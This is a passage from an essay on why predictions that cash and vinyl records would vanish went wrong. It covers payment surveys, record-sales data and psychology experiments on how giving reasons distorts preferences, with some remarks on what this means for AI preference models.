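In 2024 the ECB asked people for the three main advantages of cash over cards. The most common answer was that cash is anonymous and protects privacy (41%). The next most common were that it makes people more aware of what they spend (35%), settles a payment immediately (30%) and can be used in more situations (28%). For cards, 61% mentioned not having to carry a lot of cash, 40% speed and 36% ease. The ECB asked everyone these questions, including people who prefer to pay by card.

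All four leading reasons for cash are functional, and people can state them in a few words. None concerns custom or the feel of a banknote. A survey with set answers isn't a fair test of whether such reasons exist, but it does show that a forecaster in 2016 could have learned of several strong reasons for cash by asking. The ECB's survey that year found that 42% of people valued the clear overview of their spending that cash gave them. That share fell to 40% in 2022 and 35% in 2024. Between 2022 and 2024, the share who called cards useful for budgeting rose from 19% to 21%. Banking apps that list every purchase may be replacing cash for this purpose, though the survey didn't test that.

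The privacy of cash looks harder to replace. About six in ten people said they were concerned about privacy when they paid digitally or banked online, and a more convenient card doesn't address that concern. Here too, though, what people do doesn't always match what they say, since many of those who worry about privacy presumably also pay by card. They may value privacy, but not enough to make a trip to the cash machine.

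### The pain of paying

Psychologists have proposed that parting with money is mildly unpleasant, and more so when a person counts out notes and hands them over than when she taps a card and pays the bill weeks later. Researchers call this the pain of paying. People seldom put their reasons for choosing cash or a card in these terms.

Drazen Prelec and Duncan Simester tested how the payment method affects what people will pay in *Always Leave Home Without It* (2001). They had business students bid in a sealed auction for sports tickets, with real tickets and real payment. They told some students that the winner would pay in cash and others that the winner would pay by credit card. For tickets to a sold-out Boston Celtics basketball game, the average bid was about $61 in the card group and $29 in the cash group. Prelec and Simester thought a shortage of ready money was unlikely to explain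 the whole gap.

Bids can differ for reasons other than the pain of paying, and students had no obvious market price to guide them. In *Monopoly Money* (2008), Priya Raghubir and Joydeep Srivastava tested the mechanism more directly. People in their first experiment were willing to spend more when a credit-card logo was visible. In the second, the difference shrank when people estimated their expenses item by item instead of as a single total. That fits the idea that cards make spending less noticeable, because adding up the items draws attention back to it. The doubling in the Celtics auction is also far from typical. In *Less Cash, More Splash?* (2024), Lachlan Schomburgk, Alex Belli and Arvid Hoffmann combined 392 results from 71 papers and found that people spend more without cash, but that the effect is small.

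The pain of paying is a good candidate for a tacit reason, since a student who bid $61 could hardly have said how much of the bid was due to the card. But it does not easily explain why people still use cash. If paying with notes hurts more, people who simply follow their feelings will pay some other way, and a forecaster who left the pain out would have predicted too slow a shift to cards. The pain favours cash only among people who want to spend less and use cash to restrain themselves. These people can easily state their plan, though the feeling behind it may be tacit, and they probably account for many of the 35% who say that cash keeps them aware of their spending.

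### Cash that nobody spends

Payment surveys also leave out what most banknotes are doing, which is sitting somewhere. The value of euro notes in circulation grew from about €1.1 trillion at the end of 2015 to about €1.6 trillion at the end of 2024, while cash was losing ground in shops. Cryan's own bank noticed this. Ten months after his forecast, its research department reported that demand for euro cash was rising, according to CashEssentials' *Less cash more fraud*. (CashEssentials is a group that argues for cash.)

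Much of this money is outside the euro area, and some of it belongs to criminals, but ordinary households hold cash too. In 2024, 35% of people in the ECB's survey said they kept some cash in reserve outside their wallet, down from 37% two years earlier. The share was 57% in Slovakia and 26% in France and Belgium. In Cyprus, 12% declined to answer. Their reasons may be the simplest kind of unstated reason, which Collins describes as tacit only because someone is keeping a secret.

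A saver who keeps €2,000 in a drawer clearly prefers cash to a bank deposit for that money, though she may not make a single cash payment all year. A model of payments doesn't capture her decision, and a forecast about payments wouldn't really apply to her, but Cryan had predicted that cash itself would cease to exist.

### Gifts and red packets

If ritual has kept cash in use, gifts of money should be among the last payments to go digital. European evidence is consistent with this. When the ECB asked in 2024 how people preferred to give money to friends or family, 35% chose cash, compared with 22% who preferred it in shops. Among payments made in person between private individuals, 63% were in cash. However, these payments include pocket money and donations as well as presents, and the share may be high because private individuals don't usually have card terminals. In Greece 50% of people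 preferred to pay each other in cash, but in the Netherlands, where people presumably give presents too, 79% preferred to do so by phone or online.

China is a better test because cash has a specific customary use there. At Lunar New Year, older relatives give children banknotes in red paper envelopes, and the notes should be new. In January 2014 the messaging app WeChat introduced a digital version. A user could send money to one person or post a sum in a group chat, where the app divided it at random among the members who claimed it. Tencent, which owns WeChat, counted about 1 billion of these red packets on New Year's Eve in 2015 and about 8 billion a year later.

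The totals don't mean that billions of paper envelopes disappeared, because people can send a red packet worth a few cents to a group of colleagues, and many families still use paper. Digital packets made it convenient to transfer money, but groups also developed a custom around a feature that paper envelopes lack, which is that the app divides the money by chance. *Gift Contagion in Online Groups*, by Yuan Yuan, Tracy Liu and colleagues, studied 3.4 million WeChat users and used this random division to compare people who received more with people who received less in otherwise similar circumstances. For each additional dollar received, people sent an average of 18 cents back to the group within a day. The effect was stronger for whoever had drawn the largest share, which suggests that groups had developed a rule that the luckiest member sends the next packet.

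The ritual also helped mobile payments spread, because people had to link a bank account to WeChat to withdraw their winnings. A forecaster who had raised cash's score because of its role in the ritual would have made a worse prediction for China. A ritual helps preserve an object only if the ritual requires that object. Giving money at New Year still required a sum and a recipient, but a picture could replace the red envelope.

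### Sweden

Sweden came closest to fulfilling the forecasts. In surveys by the Riksbank, the country's central bank, the share of people who had used cash for their most recent purchase fell from 39% in 2010 to 9% in 2020. Cards were widely used, and Swish, a payment app that the big banks launched in 2012, let people pay each other and small traders by phone. Many bank branches stopped handling cash. The shops' calculation was working more or less as Arvidsson, Hedman and Segendorf had predicted.

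The Swedish government then required all food shops and pharmacies with a staffed till to accept cash, up to a limit, from 1 July 2026, as Yttergren (2026) explains in *Ny kontantlag i matbutiker 1 juli 2026*. PCh24.pl's *Gotówka to nie wybór* (2026) adds that banks must take cash deposits from individuals and firms, and that Sweden is expanding a system for offline card payments. In March the Riksbank had advised households to keep at least 1,000 kronor, about €90, in cash for each adult.

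*Läden in Schweden müssen wieder Bargeld annehmen*, a report by the Swiss public broadcaster SRF, says the Swedish government wanted to prepare the country better for a crisis and to help people who struggle without cash. SRF doubts that cash is making a real comeback. That doubt is reasonable, because the law requires shops to accept cash but doesn't require customers to use it, and Dagens PS's *Trots ny lag* (2026) found a food shop that was refusing cash anyway. Swedes may go on paying by card as often as before. If they do, a model trained on their payments will show no sign that the law changed in July 2026.

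Slovakia wrote a right to pay in cash into its constitution in 2023, and Norway strengthened customers' right to pay cash in shops in October 2024. Guillaume Lepecq, the chair of CashEssentials, says the EU is planning a regulation on compulsory acceptance of cash. He also reports that acceptance recovered slightly in the ECB's survey of companies, from 90% of firms with physical premises in 2024 to 92% in 2026. Laws are weaker evidence of what people want than people's own choices, because governments and central banks have their own interests in public money. But 62% of euro-area consumers want to keep the option of paying in cash, so such laws have some popular support.

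Preparedness for a crisis, privacy, budgeting and the needs of people without a smartphone are all very easy to recognize as reasons for keeping cash. Researchers didn't need an experiment to find them, unlike a reader's feeling that a printed book is more fully hers. The forecasters mostly had access to these reasons but gave them little or no weight, because the forecasts were about the costs of banks and shops, and those costs were in fact reducing the use of cash.

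It would be easy to add a reason such as "still works when the network is down" to a rubric, but much harder to decide how many points to give it. In a year without a blackout, nobody's payments show what that reliability is worth, and a Swedish shopkeeper in 2018 could have agreed that cash has this advantage and still stopped accepting it.

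## Vinyl records and their return after displacement

Vinyl records lost nearly all of their market to tapes, CDs and downloads, while print books kept most of theirs and cash kept a good part. Vinyl sales began to rise again in 2007. Until then, a forecast from the early 1980s that the CD would replace vinyl completely would have looked right for more than twenty years.

### Sales since the CD

Columbia Records introduced the long-playing record (LP) in 1948, and it dominated the music trade in the 1960s and 1970s. CDs reached shops in 1983. Over the next ten years the LP's share of the US market for recorded music fell from roughly 40% to 1%, according to *The vinyl* (Bartmanski and Woodward, 2013). By 2006 Americans were buying fewer than a million records a year, according to *The revenge of the real* (Sax, CJR, 2016). The true figure was probably higher, because independent shops sold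 most of the vinyl and often didn't report their sales.

US vinyl sales reached 46.8 million records in 2025, worth just over $1 billion, after 19 years of growth. These figures come from the *Year-End Revenue Report 2025* (2026) by the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the record companies' trade body. Growth then sped up, according to the RIAA's *Mid-Year Recorded Music Revenue Report* (2026).

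| Format | US revenue, 2025 | Change on 2024 | US revenue, January–June 2026 | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming | $9,475 million | +3.1% | $4,891 million | +4.7% |
| Vinyl | $1,043 million | +9.3% | $544 million | +17.7% |
| CDs | $312 million | −7.8% | $171 million | +58.6% |
| Album downloads | $111 million | −9.2% | $54 million | −3.0% |
| Ringtones | $4 million | −1.0% | $2 million | −21.2% |

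Streaming brings in 82% of revenue and vinyl about 9%, so the functional forecast was right about how most people would get their music. Its only error was the assumption that they would then have no use for records.

The 2025 dollar figures can't be compared directly with older ones because the RIAA switched that year from retail prices to wholesale value, the amount record companies receive, as Music Business Worldwide's *US wholesale recorded music revenue reached $11.5B in 2025* (2026) explains. The old method put vinyl at $1.2 billion in 2022, on 41.3 million records. Comparing that with the 2025 figure makes vinyl revenue seem to have fallen, although the number of records has risen by 13%. The Washington Times (2026) repeated a claim that vinyl had not reached $1 billion since 1983, which the RIAA's retail figure for 2022 contradicts.

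### Sound and the ritual of playing

Sound is the most obvious reason to prefer a record. In a survey of buyers published by the industry conference Making Vinyl (2022), "the sound of vinyl" ranked first among the causes of growth. But that category combined audio quality with authenticity and nostalgia, so the answer could mean that records reproduce music more accurately or that people like what the sound reminds them of. Accuracy is the less likely explanation, because sales took off just as listeners gained access to digital files that lose nothing in compression.

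In Gunning (2026), *Why are we collecting vinyl in 2026?*, a record shop owner tries to explain the appeal of vinyl as an "intangible, metaphysical warmth". This is roughly how people talk when they try to put a tacit reason into words.

Bartmanski and Woodward give the fullest account of handling and ritual. Someone has to turn an LP over halfway through, and musicians planned albums around the break. On Miles Davis's *Kind of Blue*, the melancholy "Blue in Green" closes the first side, but when the tracks play straight through, it falls in the middle of the album. The listener also has to clean the disc, look after the needle and protect the sleeve. Bartmanski and Woodward argue that enthusiasts experience this work as a kind of care, and that it makes them listen more closely. Record companies have added to the physical appeal with discs of 180 grams or more, instead of the standard 140.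 Heavier discs resist warping and feel substantial in the hand.

Their study interprets published interviews, record sleeves and articles, and includes no survey or listening test. It can therefore show what records mean to devotees, but not how many sales those meanings explain. They later interviewed musicians, shopkeepers and consumers, mainly in Berlin, Brisbane and Tokyo, for a book that the review *Vinyl* (2016) describes.

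They also credit disc jockeys with keeping vinyl alive in the 1990s, partly for functional reasons. DJs could see a track's structure in the grooves and move the disc by hand, and many singles had never been released digitally. Most of today's buyers don't need any of this. The reasons vinyl survived its worst years therefore differ from the reasons it came back, and a forecaster who interviewed DJs in 1995 would have learned little about why teenagers would buy records in 2025.

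### Buyers without a record player

Sound and ritual matter only to people who play their records. The music-data company Luminate found that just 50% of Americans who had bought vinyl in the previous year owned a record player (Music Business Worldwide, *50% of vinyl buyers in the US don’t own a record player*, 2023). Among all music listeners, 15% owned one.

Other surveys give different numbers. In 2016 the polling company ICM found that only 7% of vinyl buyers had no turntable, though another 41% had one they didn't use. Music Week's *Vinyl Alliance says Gen-Z is now the 'driving force'* reports a trade group's survey of more than 2,500 vinyl fans, in which 80% of respondents from Generation Z (roughly people in their teens and twenties) owned a record player.

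Luminate and the Vinyl Alliance could both be right, because they surveyed different groups. Luminate counted anyone who had bought a record in the past year, including people who bought one as a birthday present and beginners, who may buy a few records before they buy a player (Loudwire, 2023). The Vinyl Alliance surveyed committed fans, and about three quarters of its Generation Z respondents bought records at least once a month.

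The share of records that go unplayed can also differ from the share of buyers without a player, because buyers with players may buy more records. In an invented example, half of all buyers own a player and buy eight records a year, while the other half own none and buy two, so people with players buy 80% of the records. Luminate surveyed more than 3,900 people, but the 50% figure covers only the vinyl buyers among them.

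People can want a record without playing it. A student who owned no player told the BBC in 2016 that he hung records on his wall because they looked great. A comparison of music formats would leave out this decorative use, and a model that counts records only as a way to play music would predict that he never buys any. Records can also serve as gifts or hold their value for resale.

### Ownership, support and identity

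In 2022 the international record-industry body IFPI asked vinyl buyers in 22 countries for their main reason for buying records. Statista's *Vinyl Records* ranks physically owning the music first, followed by having records to look at, the ritual of playing them, immersion in an album, supporting artists, and reading the sleeve notes. In the Vinyl Alliance's survey, 76% of Generation Z fans cited owning a physical copy.

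One version of this reason is practical, since streaming services can lose albums, and Fortune (2026) describes young subscribers who are tired of paying for libraries they don't own. But permanence doesn't seem to be the main attraction, because download revenue keeps falling even though a downloaded album is also a permanent copy and usually costs far less than the record. In Bartmanski and Woodward's price comparison, one popular album of 2011 cost $15 on vinyl and $7 as a download. People who say they want to own music seem to mean owning an object, which agrees with the experiments in which people felt more ownership of printed books than of digital ones.

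Supporting the artist is a functional reason that buyers can easily state. Headphonesty's *CD Sales Are Growing Six Times Faster Than Vinyl in 2026* (2026) estimates that a CD costs about $2 to make and sells for $10 to $15, while a stream pays about $0.003. At those rates, an independent musician makes as much from selling one CD at a concert as from roughly 2,700 to 4,300 streams. Labels or shops take much of that money on other sales, but the motive is plausible, and 62% of the Generation Z fans surveyed by the Vinyl Alliance mentioned it.

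The wish to support artists can't explain every vinyl purchase. The best-selling LP in the US from 2009 to 2011 was the Beatles' *Abbey Road* (1969), and few of its buyers can have thought the band needed financial support. Artists also earn nothing from second-hand sales, and fans who only wanted to support an artist could buy a T-shirt instead of a record.

Luminate's research on "superfans", who spend more time and money on music than most people, bears more directly on identity. They treat music as an expression of who they are and want others to know their taste. A streaming history shows that taste poorly because visitors can't see it. Nostalgia also plays a part. *The Physical Music Revival Is No Longer Just About Vinyl* (Henshall, 2026) analyses Luminate's 2026 figures, in which nostalgia was an important factor for 54% of vinyl buyers from Generation X, who grew up with records,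 and 49% from Generation Z, who didn't.

### Limited editions

Record companies have also changed what they sell, and many new records come in coloured vinyl, numbered runs or versions exclusive to one shop. Taylor Swift's *The Life of a Showgirl* sold about 1.6 million vinyl copies in the US in 2025, or 3% of all records sold there. The album also came out in 18 CD versions, each with different artwork.

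Chart rules reward buying several versions of the same album. Billboard, which compiles the main US charts, counts each purchased copy as much as 1,250 streams by paying subscribers, so a fan who buys four versions adds as much to the album's total as 5,000 of those streams. She may like all four covers or may want the album to reach number one. The sales figures are the same either way, and they don't show whether four people each wanted a record or one person bought all four.

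Scarcity works in a similar way. Bartmanski and Woodward describe independent musicians who refuse to reprint a record even when it would sell, so that early copies keep their value. Some of the demand for vinyl is therefore a response to how companies and artists supply it, which makes sales a poor measure of how much people like the format itself. Supply can't be the whole explanation, because companies have tried to sell many collectibles that nobody wanted.

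### What CDs can test

Comparing records with CDs is a rough way to separate these explanations. Like a record, a CD is an object that a fan can own, collect and display, and buying one supports the artist. But playing a CD involves little of the ritual, because the listener doesn't turn it over, lower a needle or do much to look after it. If vinyl returned mainly because of ritual, CD sales should have kept declining.

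CDs declined for a long time. In 2022, vinyl revenue rose by 17.2% while CD revenue fell by 17.6%. *Vinyl Sales Top $1 Billion*, an article in the hi-fi magazine eCoustics, concluded from the 2025 figures that the CD's long-term direction was clear. But in the first half of 2026, CD revenue rose by 58.6%.

That figure overstates the change in what people wanted. Luminate, which tracks sales to customers, found a rise of only 16%, to 16.3 million CDs, which implies about 14.1 million a year earlier. The RIAA, which counts record companies' sales minus returns, reported a rise from 12.0 million to 17.5 million. Customers apparently bought more CDs than record companies supplied in early 2025, and fewer in early 2026. Shops running down their stock and then rebuilding it would produce this pattern, though the two organisations don't cover exactly the same sellers. The same gap appears for vinyl,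 where the RIAA reported a 20.9% rise in units and Luminate only 2.4%.

Much of the remaining growth came from Korean pop music. BTS released five CD versions of one album and sold about 567,000 copies, according to Mixmag's *CD sales in the US rising quicker than vinyl* (2026). Luminate puts the rise in US CD sales without K-pop at 6.7%, which is still faster than vinyl. CDs also grew faster than vinyl in Australia, where the industry body ARIA (2026) reported that CD revenue rose by 29.6% in 2025 while vinyl rose by 4.1%.

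About half of American Generation Z and millennial CD buyers own no CD player. Stuff's *CD sales are booming again* (2026) quotes Luminate's explanation that the CD has become "an affordable collectible". Price probably matters a good deal. A new CD costs $10 to $15 and a new record $25 to $40, and 29% of the Generation Z fans surveyed by the Vinyl Alliance had cut down on records or stopped buying them because of rising prices. Some collectors may have moved to CDs for a functional reason, their lower price.

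So a physical format can grow with very little ritual attached to it. But CDs also offered ownership and collecting throughout the years when vinyl rose and CDs fell, so these can't by themselves explain vinyl's return either. Something records have and CDs lack must have contributed, whether the ritual, the sound, the large sleeve or simply the novelty of vinyl after a long absence. Sales alone can't show which of these mattered, but an experiment that varied them one at a time could.

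### Two accounts of old technologies that last

Management researchers have studied similar cases, and their two main explanations have different implications for prediction. The first comes from Swiss watches. Battery-powered quartz watches appeared in 1969 and made mechanical watches largely obsolete for telling the time. Switzerland's share of the world's watch exports by value fell from 55% to about 30% in a decade, and by 1983 two thirds of its watchmaking jobs had gone. That year the historian David Landes wrote of the master craftsmen that "their time has come and probably gone". By 2008 Switzerland's share was back at 55%, led by mechanical watches.

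Raffaelli (2013), in *Mechanisms of Technology Re-Emergence and Identity Change in a Mature Field*, attributes the recovery to the Swiss companies redefining the watch. Through their leadership, public claims and marketing, they turned it from a precision instrument into a fashion accessory and then a luxury good. He calls this "creating new value for old technologies" in the subtitle of the published version, *Technology Reemergence* (2018). His evidence comes from archives and interviews in a single industry, so it supports his account of how the makers redefined the watch more strongly than the claim that sales would have stayed low if they hadn't.

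The second explanation puts less weight on the makers' persuasion. Adner and Snow (2010), in *'Old' Technology Responses to 'New' Technology Threats*, argue that a company that stays with an old technology can either race, by improving the old product to hold off the new one, or retreat to customers whom the old product still suits better. Retreat is possible because customers always differed, and the new technology reveals those differences. Klein (2009), in *Niche Markets for Obsolete Technologies*, repeats some of their examples. Hospitals kept one-way pagers because the low-powered signals interfere less with medical equipment, and calligraphers kept fountain pens. The hospitals' reason was entirely functional, so a technology's survival in a niche doesn't prove that people kept it out of sentiment.

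If Adner and Snow are right about vinyl, some listeners in 1980 already loved the sleeves and sides of LPs, but no one could have identified them from sales. Someone who bought an album on LP rather than tape might have wanted the large sleeve, or might have owned a turntable and no tape player. A good interviewer might have told these buyers apart.

Raffaelli's account suggests that the return was harder to forecast. If companies later gave people new reasons to want the old product, no survey or sales data from 1983 could have contained those reasons, and it would be unfair to say that a forecaster omitted them. Vinyl seems to fit both accounts. The DJs were a niche of the kind Adner and Snow describe, while heavy pressings and numbered editions look more like Raffaelli's redefined watch. Bartmanski and Woodward add that records became special partly because they were no longer normal.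 In 1975, turning the record over was an ordinary part of playing music, and listeners might well have called it a nuisance.

### Technologies that didn't come back

Print books, cash, vinyl and Swiss watches are well-known examples because they survived. Cases chosen for that reason can show how a prediction failed, but not how often such predictions fail or whether technologies with strong sensory, ritual and identity appeal survive more often than others.

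Writers on the subject often choose only successes as examples. Sax's list of returning technologies in CJR contains nothing else: vinyl, recording tape, cinema film, instant photographs, board games, paper notebooks, whiteboards and physical shops. The RIAA's accounts include many failures. *6.9% Growth Outpaces US Inflation as Streaming, Physical and Sync Revenues Rise* (RIAA, 2026) groups cassettes, CD singles, MiniDiscs, music videos on disc and two kinds of high-quality audio disc under "Other Physical". Together they earned $16.5 million in the first half of 2026, about 3% of what vinyl earned. Some people surely enjoyed winding a cassette with a pencil or making a tape for a friend, but this did not keep cassettes in the mainstream.

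Looking only at technologies that survived can be misleading. Suppose forecasters predicted the end of 100 technologies, and 80 disappeared on schedule while 20 survived. If people had strong sensory, ritual or identity reasons to keep 12 of the 20 survivors (60%), a writer who looked only at survivors would find 12 persuasive stories about forecasters who ignored such reasons. But if people had equally strong reasons to keep 48 of the 80 that disappeared (also 60%), those reasons would not have helped predict which technologies would last.

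A fair sample would have to start from the predictions. Researchers could collect every forecast of displacement from a set of newspapers, trade journals and consultants' reports over a period such as 1980 to 2010, keeping only those with a date and something measurable. Readers who didn't know the outcomes would then record which reasons each forecast had considered. They would also use documents of the time to rate how strongly people were attached to the old technology and how large the practical gain from switching was. Both ratings are needed because a large gain can overwhelm a real attachment, as it did with printed encyclopaedias. The sample should also include forecasts that were too cautious about displacement. If forecasters neglect attachment, they should err mostly by predicting that things will vanish sooner than they do, and mostly about things people were attached to.

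The researchers would also need to decide in advance when to check each forecast and what to measure. A prediction that vinyl was finished would be judged correct on 2006 sales but wrong on 2025 sales. A prediction that vinyl would never again be the main way Americans buy music is still correct, measured by share of revenue.

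## What happens when people are asked for their reasons

Surveys of readers, shoppers and record buyers turned up many reasons that forecasters had ignored. But people may name a reason that had no influence on them, or looking for one may change what they prefer. Psychologists have studied both problems since the 1970s. Their results matter for preference models because the people who label training data often have to explain their choices.

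### Reasons that made no difference

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a mock consumer survey in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

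In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later had to name a detergent. One pair, "ocean" and "moon", was meant to prompt the answer "Tide". Across eight such cues, the average frequency of the prompted answers doubled from 10% to 20%. Students gave reasons such as that their mothers used Tide or that they liked the box.

People also cite influences that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Of the students who read the description, 86% said it had increased the scene's emotional impact. But the average impact ratings of students who read it and students who didn't differed by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale.

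Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked for their reasons work out what would plausibly cause such a choice, much as an observer would, rather than remembering how they decided. In several of the experiments, people who had only read a description of the situation guessed the same causes that the participants reported. On this account, people give the right reason whenever the real cause is also the plausible one.

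Nisbett and Wilson reverse Polanyi's remark, concluding that people sometimes tell more than they can know. Written justifications can therefore include reasons that had no effect and omit some that did. The survey in which sound ranked first among the causes of vinyl's growth may have this problem, since anyone would expect a record buyer to mention sound.

### How far the pessimism goes

Nisbett and Wilson said they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, also dispute what the stocking experiment shows. Suppose a shopper works from left to right and switches to each new pair unless it seems worse than the last. If the pairs are identical, she ends up choosing the right-most one. She did choose by quality, as she says, and position mattered only because it set the order in which she looked.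 Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views one apartment a day and takes the one seen on Thursday. Nobody would say the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that choice.

A philosophical commentary printed with Newell and Shanks' review adds that people choosing between identical stockings have no good reason to find, so any reason they offer is bound to be wrong, and the task is a poor test of introspection. According to the encyclopaedia article *Introspection illusion*, Wilson himself had conceded by 2002 that the 1977 claims went too far.

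Evidence also suggests that people know a fair amount about their own judgements. In one study that Newell and Shanks review, family doctors decided whether to prescribe drugs for 130 invented patients. The researchers calculated from these decisions how much weight each doctor gave to 13 facts, such as age and cholesterol level. Ten months later, each doctor looked at 12 of these sets of weights and picked the three most likely to be their own. Their picks included their own set 48% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

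People tend to be better at recognising their own weights than at stating them. In two earlier studies of this kind, weights calculated from people's decisions almost always predicted their other decisions better than the weights they stated. (Spangher and colleagues make a similar comparison with AI models.) This comparison somewhat favours the calculated weights, because people state their weights once, at the end, while the calculation draws on every decision. When other researchers used structured interviews instead, the policies flight instructors described predicted their judgements better than the calculated weights did for 12 of 19 instructors.

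### Explaining a choice one didn't make

Experiments on "choice blindness" avoid the problem of identical options. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the switches. Some justified their choice with a detail that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

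Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, repeated the trick with supermarket shoppers, who tasted two jams or smelled two teas and chose their favourite. The researchers then secretly swapped the contents of the jars and asked the shoppers to sample what they thought was their favourite again and explain their choice. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps, and no more than half even with pairs as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

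These people had real differences to judge, so the commentary's objection to the stockings doesn't apply. A shopper who praises the grapefruit jam she has just rejected can't be reporting why she preferred the other one. But some shoppers may have had only a slight preference or paid little attention, so their fluent explanations don't show that people with strong preferences would also explain a choice they hadn't made. In later work on faces, Johansson and colleagues found that people who had accepted a switched photograph became more likely to choose that face when they saw the pair again. Explaining the wrong choice, or just believing they had made it, seems to have changed their preferences.

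### The jam study

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, tested whether looking for reasons makes preferences worse by having 49 students taste five strawberry jams. Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel describe the procedure in *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making*. The jams came 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th in a magazine's ranking of 45 brands, based on the judgement of seven trained tasters. Half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, and the others wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. The experimenter threw away the lists of reasons so that students wouldn't feel they had to defend them. Everyone then rated the jams from 1 to 9.

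The control group's ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ranking. The average was 0.11 in the group that gave reasons, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A student whose ranking of the five jams matched the experts' except that the best and middle jams were swapped would have a correlation of 0.6. If the best and second-worst jams were swapped instead, the correlation would be 0.1.

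Agreement with experts is a questionable measure of a good preference, because a student who likes a cheap jam isn't making a mistake. The timing is also a problem. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract from a later book by Newell and Shanks, points out that most students wrote their reasons after tasting all five jams. They may have partly forgotten the tastes and relied on whatever was easy to remember. In an early version, five students gave their reasons straight after tasting each jam and agreed with the experts more closely, but five people are too few to be conclusive.

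Wilson and Schooler also studied 243 students who were choosing university courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others rated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than the control group's. Rating every attribute seems to have reduced agreement in a different way from analysing reasons, by making the courses look more alike.

### The poster study

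Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, judged people's choices by their own later satisfaction instead of by expert opinion. They showed 43 female students five posters, two of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh and three humorous ones, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". About half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the rest answered questions about their studies and career plans. All the students rated the posters and were then unexpectedly offered one to take home. They chose from rolled-up copies while alone in the room, so the experimenter couldn't see which one they took.

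In the control group, 20 of 21 students (95%) took a painting, compared with 14 of 22 (64%) among those who had given reasons. An average of 25 days later, a different experimenter telephoned the students and asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and how much they would sell it for. The students who had given reasons were less satisfied, averaging −0.26 on a combined score with an overall average of zero, compared with +0.26 for the control group.

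Wilson and colleagues explain this with an example. A woman looks at a Monet and likes it. Her reaction depends on many features, and she doesn't know how much each one contributes. When someone asks her why she feels that way, she looks for features that are easy to describe and sound like sensible reasons. She may think that the colours are slightly unpleasant and that a haystack is a dull subject. She concludes from this that she doesn't like the painting much, and chooses another. After a few weeks at home the reasons have faded, she looks at pictures in her usual way again, and she regrets the choice.

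The students' written reasons fit the early steps. They gave about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them (1.95 against 0.92 per poster), although the control group hardly ever wanted one. For the paintings, the numbers were closer (1.59 and 1.20). The attitude implied by a student's reasons also correlated strongly with the ratings she then gave (0.93 on average). A wish to appear consistent may explain part of that correlation, but it doesn't explain why the reasons favoured the humorous posters.

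The last step has weaker support. If regret comes from having picked the wrong kind of poster, students who gave reasons and still took a painting should have been as happy as control students who took one. They scored −0.10, while those control students scored +0.23. That gap is most of the overall difference, so the switch to humorous posters can't explain all of it. Only six of the students reached by telephone had given reasons and taken a humorous poster, too few for a firm comparison.

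A preference model trained on these choices would learn very different scores from the two groups. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a split of 20 to 1 gives the paintings a lead of ln(20), or 3.0, and a split of 14 to 8 gives them a lead of 0.6. The first number is very uncertain, because one more control student taking a cat would have reduced it to about 2.3. Still, a chatbot trained on the second group's choices would be much more likely to recommend the cat posters than one trained on the first group's, although the posters and the students' usual taste would be the same.

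In the poster study, giving reasons favoured whatever students could easily put into words, which in this case was the appeal of a joke. The study doesn't show that giving reasons favours functional reasons, because nobody needs a poster for a practical purpose, and 22% of the reasons students gave were feelings or memories, such as a sense of calm.

### Expertise and replications

Giving reasons seems to affect people less when they know the subject. Wilson and colleagues divided the students by how many art courses they had taken. Among students who had taken fewer courses, the average rating of the paintings was 7.4 in the control group and 5.6 for those who gave reasons. The corresponding averages for students who had taken more courses were 6.3 and 6.5. The suggested explanation is that knowledgeable people have more consistent opinions, so whichever reasons come to mind tend to point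 the same way. The difference between the two levels of knowledge was not statistically significant, and only 35 students reported how many art courses they had taken.

In *Effects of Reasons Analysis on the Accuracy of Predicting Basketball Games*, Jamin Halberstadt and Gary Levine (1999) asked self-described basketball experts to predict the results of tournament games. Despite their expertise, those who analysed their reasons picked fewer winners than those who didn't.

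The effect of asking for reasons also depends on the kind of object. Wilson and colleagues expect no harm from analysing one's reasons for liking a can opener, because the few plausible reasons are probably the real ones. If they are right, asking for reasons would distort preferences about functional goods only a little and preferences about paintings more. This would bias a collection of labels towards the functional even if every rater answered honestly.

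The jam and poster studies were small, and later failures to replicate a related claim have made psychologists more cautious. In 2006 Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues reported that 60% of people picked the best of four imaginary cars after being distracted by puzzles, but only 25% did after thinking carefully. They concluded that the unconscious mind handles complex decisions better. *Are complex decisions better left to the unconscious?* reports further failed replications, and The MIT Press Reader describes a large experiment, with almost 400 participants, that found no advantage for distraction. These failures count against the idea that people decide better by not thinking, but they don't directly test whether writing down reasons changes a preference. That could happen even if the unconscious mind is no better at complex decisions.

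A closely related finding has held up better. In 1990 Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler reported that people who described a bank robber's face in words were then worse at picking him out from photographs. More than 20 laboratories repeated the experiment for a joint report in 2014, and accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points when people wrote the description shortly before they saw the photographs. The effect concerns memory rather than taste, but it shows that putting an impression into words can interfere with using it.

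### Reasons that are easier to defend

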